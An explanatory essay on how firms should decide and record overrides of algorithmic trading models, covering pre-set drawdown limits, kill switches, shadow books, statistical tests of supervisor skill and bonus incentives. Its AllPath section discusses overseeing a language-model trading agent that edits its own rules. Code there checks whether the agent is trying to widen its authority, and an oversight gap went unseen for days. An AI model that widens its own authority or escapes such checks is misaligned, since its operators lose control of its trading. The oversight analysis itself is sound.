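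Losses in trading can also be larger and more sudden than those in the field studies. A supervisor who wrongly trusts a trading model could bankrupt the firm, while a merchant who wrongly trusts the tool is left with some unsold brake pads. Average results are a poor guide to such cases, because preventing one ruinous loss can outweigh the cost of many needless overrides. The tools in the field studies also worked as designed, so the evidence applies to overrides for degradation or noise and gives no reason to hesitate over a suspected malfunction.

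### When overrides added value

People did best when they had relevant information that the model lacked, when the model had little history to learn from, and when they made a large change for a specific reason. Combinations of people and AI also did better when the people were the stronger of the two at that particular task. Applied to trading, these conditions separate overrides that may look much alike on the day:

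| Condition | An override that meets it | An override that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a relevant fact | Excluding a share after the company withdraws its accounts, while the model still reads the old figures | Excluding a share because the whole industry looks expensive |
| The model has little relevant history | Limiting the position in a company that joined the stock market six weeks ago | Limiting the position in a company with 20 years of prices after one bad week |
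| The size of the change fits the reason | Removing a position when the reason for holding it has gone | Trimming every position by 3% after a loss |
| The person is better at this kind of decision | Checking whether a legal ruling lets a merger go ahead, with a lawyer's advice | Predicting tomorrow's price from a chart that the model also reads |

These conditions come from separate studies, and no experiment has tested them together on a trading desk. A supervisor can usually check the first in a few minutes by finding out whether the fact is in the model's data. The last is the hardest to check, because the people who made hiring and bail decisions worse by overruling models presumably thought they met it too.

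## How should decisions to intervene be made and recorded?

Most people who overrule a model believe at the time that they have a good reason, and they tend to remember the times they were right. A firm can guard against this by making as many decisions about intervening as possible before any money is lost, and recording the rest as it makes them. Regulators already require some of these steps for malfunctions. The others are based on the costs and error rates in earlier sections rather than on a trial on a trading desk.

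### Limits written before launch

A limit chosen during a drawdown is hard to trust, because whoever chooses it knows on which side today's loss will fall. Before launching the $100 million model, the firm could fill in a sheet like this:

| Entry | What the firm writes |
|---|---|
| Expected profit | $10 million a year, after correcting the backtest |
| Ordinary range | Between a loss of $6 million and a profit of $26 million in nine years out of ten |
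| Review, with no change in size | When a CUSUM chart set for one false alarm every two years signals |
| Halve the positions | At a drawdown of $15 million |
| Pause | At a drawdown of $20 million |
| Stop at once | At any sign of a malfunction |

The firm then knows roughly how often it will take each step by mistake when the model is healthy. At full size, a healthy model reaches the $15 million limit about once every nine and a half years and the $20 million limit about once every 29 years.

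The PRA expects firms to set their risk controls with a range of market conditions in mind, including hypothetical crises. ESMA wants trading, risk and compliance staff to agree on order limits. It makes sense to set drawdown limits the same way, so that the supervisor doesn't set their own limits alone.

### Emergency stops and other overrides

Anyone who monitors the model should be able to stop it without permission if they suspect a malfunction. The PRA leaves it to the firm to decide who may stop trading and on what grounds, so the firm should state this rule explicitly in its policy. The PRA also expects firms to check how quickly their kill switches work, and *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of RTS 6, requires a yearly test of a firm's continuity arrangements, which include shutting a model down.

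A supervisor who is tired of losing could misuse this freedom by calling a bad week a malfunction. To prevent that, whoever stops the model should name a specific sign of malfunction in the orders, positions or data. By the end of the day, they should either restart the model or get a second person to agree to keep it off.

Any other override should need a written reason and a second person's approval from the start, although RTS 6 doesn't require either. In the written reason, the supervisor should identify a fact the model lacks or a limit it has breached, and say what would prove their judgment wrong. A reason such as "technology shares look expensive" meets neither requirement. The second person's pay shouldn't depend on the model's profit.

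### Reducing in stages and restarting

A supervisor who suspects that the model is degrading can halve its positions before pausing it, which halves the cost of being wrong. The supervisor may also find it easier to return to full size from half size than from zero.

The firm should set separate conditions for restarting a paused model, because people are reluctant to return to a strategy that has just lost money. It can base them on the drawdown in the shadow book, since a paused model earns nothing and so can never recover its actual losses. For example, the model could return to half size when the shadow drawdown falls below $15 million and to full size when it falls below $10 million. If neither happens within six months, the firm should have to choose between retraining the model and retiring it.

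After a malfunction, the firm should find the cause, test the repair and check that its positions match the exchange's records. It can then restart the model with small trades. The FCA found that firms introduced algorithms slowly and watched their first pilot trades closely. They gave an established algorithm the same scrutiny when it entered a new market. López de Prado's life cycle for a strategy, as CXO Advisory summarises it, runs from embargo and paper trading (trading without real money) through graduation and re-allocation to decommissioning. After a major repair, a model could reasonably go back to paper trading.

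An emergency stop should last until somebody ends it, because the PRA expects a person to restart trading after a kill switch. A discretionary override should expire on its own, perhaps after ten trading days, unless two people renew it for a reason that still holds. Otherwise a temporary cut can become permanent because nobody revisits it.

### Do fixed limits fail in new conditions?

Limits based on past data can be wrong when markets change. If the $100 million model's volatility doubled while its Sharpe ratio stayed at 1, it would be more than $15 million below its peak 22% of the time instead of 5%. A supervisor who followed the limit would keep cutting back a model that was still working.

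The firm can deal with this change in advance by shrinking positions as volatility rises, which keeps the model's yearly volatility near $10 million and the dollar limits meaningful. But no formula covers every situation. In August 2007, for example, a fixed limit could have forced a fund to sell on Thursday, the day before prices recovered.

One reply is to allow exceptions to the limit, provided the supervisor records each one before the limit takes effect. The supervisor should write down what has changed in the market, when the exception ends and what loss would end it sooner. If the firm finds after a few years that the supervisor has waived the limit five times out of six, it will know the limit has little effect and can either enforce it or choose a better one.

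This reply is mostly convincing. But an articulate supervisor can always describe some way the market is new, and five exceptions are far too few to show whether they made money. The firm should therefore keep one limit that nobody can waive, based on the largest loss the firm could survive.

Supervisors shouldn't approve their own exceptions. The PRA expects a firm's list of controls to show who can change each setting and which values need no authorisation. ESMA says firms must timestamp, approve and record every material change to an algorithm, including changes to risk thresholds and kill-switch logic. Some firms in the FCA's review looked for material changes that staff had wrongly treated as minor.

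### The intervention log and the shadow book

Each dated entry in the intervention log records a decision: the evidence the supervisor had seen, whether they suspected malfunction, degradation or noise, how probable they thought that cause was, what they did, when the override expires and who approved it. The log should also include overrides the supervisor seriously considered and rejected. Without them, the firm can't tell whether the supervisor was right to leave the model alone.

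The shadow book shows how much money the overrides made or lost. To keep it, the firm runs the same version of the model on the same live data, but with the positions it would have held without any overrides, because a model's next order usually depends on its current positions. The firm then subtracts estimated trading costs from the shadow profit. The profit added by overrides is the real profit minus this shadow profit.

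Here is an invented month for the $100 million model:

| Override | What happened next | Profit added |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked a $2 million purchase of a takeover target at $54, because the offer was $55 | The deal closed at $55 | −$0.04 million |
| Halved all positions for three days after a bad week | The full model made $0.90 million; cutting and restoring the positions cost $0.10 million | −$0.55 million |
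| Closed a $2 million short position before company results, because it "felt risky" | The share rose 8% | +$0.16 million |
| Blocked a trade caused by an unadjusted share split | The trade would have lost money | +$0.03 million |
| Total | Shadow profit $1.40 million, real profit $1.00 million | −$0.40 million |

Half of the overrides made money, but all of them together cost $400,000. The supervisor lost a little by blocking the takeover trade, despite having a good reason, and gained by closing the short position for a poor one. A firm that looked only at the last column would encourage supervisors to intervene for poor reasons.

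Halving the positions was a mistake, but a less costly one than it appears from the table. Holding half-size positions for three days reduced expected profit by about $60,000 and added $100,000 in trading costs. The other $390,000 was bad luck, and chance alone could easily have made the result half a million dollars better or worse than expected.

The shadow book only estimates what the model would have earned without overrides. In months without overrides, its profit should closely match the real profit. If the two typically differ by $0.5 million over a year, they differ by about $0.14 million in a month, so a measured monthly effect of overrides smaller than that is weak evidence. The shadow copy of a broken model may keep sending absurd orders, so the firm should judge stops for malfunctions separately, by whether the warning sign was present.

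The reviewer should choose some log entries at random. A reviewer who examines only the overrides that lost money will miss the supervisor's poor decisions that happened not to lose money. Some firms in the FCA's review chose closed market-abuse alerts at random in the same way.

### How long it takes to measure a supervisor's skill

Suppose half of all overrides would succeed by chance, and a skilled supervisor succeeds 55% of the time. With the same error rates as in the earlier tests (5% significance and 80% power), the number of independent overrides the firm needs is

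n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 617

At that point the pass mark is a success rate of about 53.3%. A supervisor who makes one override a week would need almost 12 years to get there. Greater skill shows up sooner:

| True success rate | Overrides needed | Time at one a week |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 12 years |
| 60% | 153 | 3 years |
| 65% | 67 | 16 months |
| 70% | 37 | 9 months |

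Few people could expect to be right 70% of the time about share prices, though it may be realistic for spotting bad data.

The real wait is longer because overrides are rarely independent. If positions last ten trading days, two overrides made in the same week depend largely on the same market moves. López de Prado (2018), in *The Myth and Reality of Financial Machine Learning*, compares this kind of overlap to a laboratory where someone spills blood from each test tube into the next nine, so that each sample contains other patients' blood.

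The 50% starting point can also be wrong. In the earlier trend-following example, a supervisor who cancels trades at random is right 60% of the time and still loses money. A fairer test is to have a computer cancel the same number of trades at random, thousands of times, and compare the supervisor's profit with the results.

A firm can learn about overrides in general much faster than about any one supervisor's. Twelve supervisors who each make one override a week produce 624 in a year. If the overrides were independent, that would be enough to find out whether overriding helps at this firm, or whether overrides based on facts the model lacks do better than those based on opinions. The firm would still learn very little about any one supervisor from 52 overrides.

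### Testing the supervisor's decisions like a strategy

In his 2015 slides, López de Prado proposes judging the hiring, oversight and dismissal of portfolio managers as a strategy in its own right, which he calls a quantitative meta-strategy. If the supervisor's decisions follow written rules, the firm can test and improve those rules before using them, and apply them the same way whoever is on duty.

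One of his rules detects when a manager has started to trade differently. A program simulates many possible histories from the manager's approved record and finds where the recent results fall among them. In one example, 10% of returns come from a bad state with an average loss of 2.5%. When that share rises to 20%, the calculated probability that the manager has changed slowly approaches 1.

The firm can test a rule like this on thousands of simulated models, some healthy and some degraded, and count the mistakes. This avoids a 12-year wait because the firm knows the true state of every simulated model. The earlier calculation that pausing the $100 million model at every $5 million drawdown costs $3.7 million a year is a simple test of this kind. The work seems justified, since Bailey and López de Prado estimate that wrongly dismissing skilled managers costs a large firm tens of millions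 of dollars a year.

But simulations can't measure how well a supervisor judges a takeover or a strange price. Testing the rules on the firm's own history brings back the risk of overfitting. With 20 healthy models, a firm would see only about 21 breaches of the $15 million limit in ten years. Someone who tried 45 stopping rules on those 21 episodes would probably find one that looked excellent by luck.

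In his 2018 slides, López de Prado also suggests a method for judgement, called meta-labelling. A second program learns when to follow a first model's decisions and how much to bet on them. The first model can be a person acting on intuition. He recommends the method when the first model catches most of the real opportunities but also raises many false ones. The supervisor in the earlier example, who caught 18 of 20 real faults but was right only 16% of the time, fits this description.

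The slides give no results for human decisions. One supervisor produces only about 50 examples a year, far too few to train such a program on. Pooling several supervisors' logs would help. It might also help to use a much simpler version, in which the firm stops accepting a type of reason after interventions made for that reason have lost money across the whole desk for several years.

### AllPath: approval beforehand or review afterwards?

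*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a language-model trading agent that proposes changes to its own rules. It trades with simulated money at real market prices. Each strategy is a file that sets out the reason for a position and the rules for buying and selling. The agent reviews its day every night and may propose a new version of the file. Code checks that the file hasn't changed in the meantime and that the agent isn't trying to give itself more authority.

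From 11 to 27 August 2026, the agent's nightly proposals took effect only if the human operator approved them. The operator approved four of the six. The first corrected the limit on a position's weight, which was entered as 12, meaning 12%. Elsewhere in the file, 20% was entered as 0.2, so the limit had no effect.

The operator rejected two proposals to buy semiconductor shares near their current price, believing that the rally was a swing within a cycle. Such an opinion about the market is usually a weak reason to overrule a model. Zhang reports no returns, so it is unclear whether the rejections helped. The approval form made giving a reason optional, and the operator wrote this one down on 12 September, 16 days after the second rejection and after seeing what the market did next.

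For the next five weeks, changes from the nightly review took effect automatically if they passed the code's checks, and all 56 did. These changes added 19 rules. The operator later removed 11 of them, a median of eight days after the agent added them.

| | Approval beforehand | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed in the nightly review | 6 | 56 |
| Result | 4 approved, 2 rejected | All applied; 11 of 19 new rules later removed |
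| Time until a decision or change | Median 8.8 hours, longest 80.7 hours | About two minutes |
| Time an unwanted rule stayed in force | None | Median 8 days, longest 17 days |

An 8.8-hour wait for approval hardly matters for a rule about positions that last for weeks, but it matters more for single orders. The agent's own notes record approval delays of 20 to 120 minutes, and one sale intended for above $1,050 went through at $1,038. Reviewing changes afterwards avoids the delay, but an unwanted rule could by then have been in use for more than a week. Prior approval therefore seems better for changes that add risk, while a firm can review small, reversible ones later, preferably on a fixed date within a day or two.

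Approval works only if the screen is accurate. AllPath recalculates what each approval would do when the operator views it. In a demonstration, an order triggered at $154.62 shows a current price of $164.15, so the operator can see that the stock is no longer a bargain. But at one point, all four live strategies went unmonitored for days with their stop-losses inactive, although every page looked normal. The operator found the problem by hand, and the system now displays a permanent warning on any unmonitored strategy. A trading firm could mark every override in force the same way.

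One deployment proves little about which policy is better. The only operator was also the paper's first author, and the two policies ran one after the other in different markets. Two rejections out of six are compatible with a true rejection rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%. Four of the 11 removals were of a single rule that the agent had added to four strategies on the same day, so they weren't separate judgements. Zhang acknowledges that the operator may also have removed some rules for reasons other than their quality. But the operator had little time to remove rules that the agent added near the end, so 11 may be too low. It's also unclear whether the operator would have rejected the same rules beforehand.

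### Who gets blamed?

Zhang points out that the operator had attention and pride at stake, and that real money might make a person more vigilant or more anxious. A supervisor also has a job to protect.

If a supervisor leaves a losing model running, everyone can see the loss and who was supervising, but the profit missed by stopping a healthy model goes unrecorded unless the firm keeps a shadow book. In the earlier three-month example, the firm should stop the model only if degradation is at least 77% probable. A supervisor accountable for losses and trading costs, but not for missed profit, would stop it at 20%.

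A supervisor who suspects a malfunction can instead feel pressure to delay intervening. The whole desk notices if they halt a profitable model over a false alarm, and waiting for a colleague's opinion lets them share the responsibility. A supervisor who helped to build the model may also be slow to conclude that it is broken.

Bonuses can make either bias worse. Suppose the supervisor receives a share of any profit for the year but pays nothing towards a loss, and the $100 million model is $5 million down with three months left. Stopping it guarantees no bonus. Letting it run gives a 31% chance of finishing the year in profit if the model is healthy and a 16% chance if it is worthless. A supervisor who has already reached a cap on the bonus, however, gains nothing by letting a good model run.

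The firm can reduce these biases by judging a decision by what the supervisor knew at the time, as recorded in the log. An emergency stop based on a genuine warning sign was correct even if the cause turned out to be harmless. The firm shouldn't blame a supervisor for an ordinary drawdown if they left the model alone while it was within its limits. Limits written before launch let the supervisor show that the loss was within the range the firm had accepted.

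Paying supervisors each month according to the shadow book would mainly reward chance, since most of the $400,000 lost in the invented month was luck. It might also discourage a supervisor from acting on a decisive fact. López de Prado lists the feeling of tighter scrutiny as a drawback of his own approach. Supervisors who expect the firm to use every entry against them will write vaguer ones, so whoever reviews the log probably shouldn't also set their bonuses.
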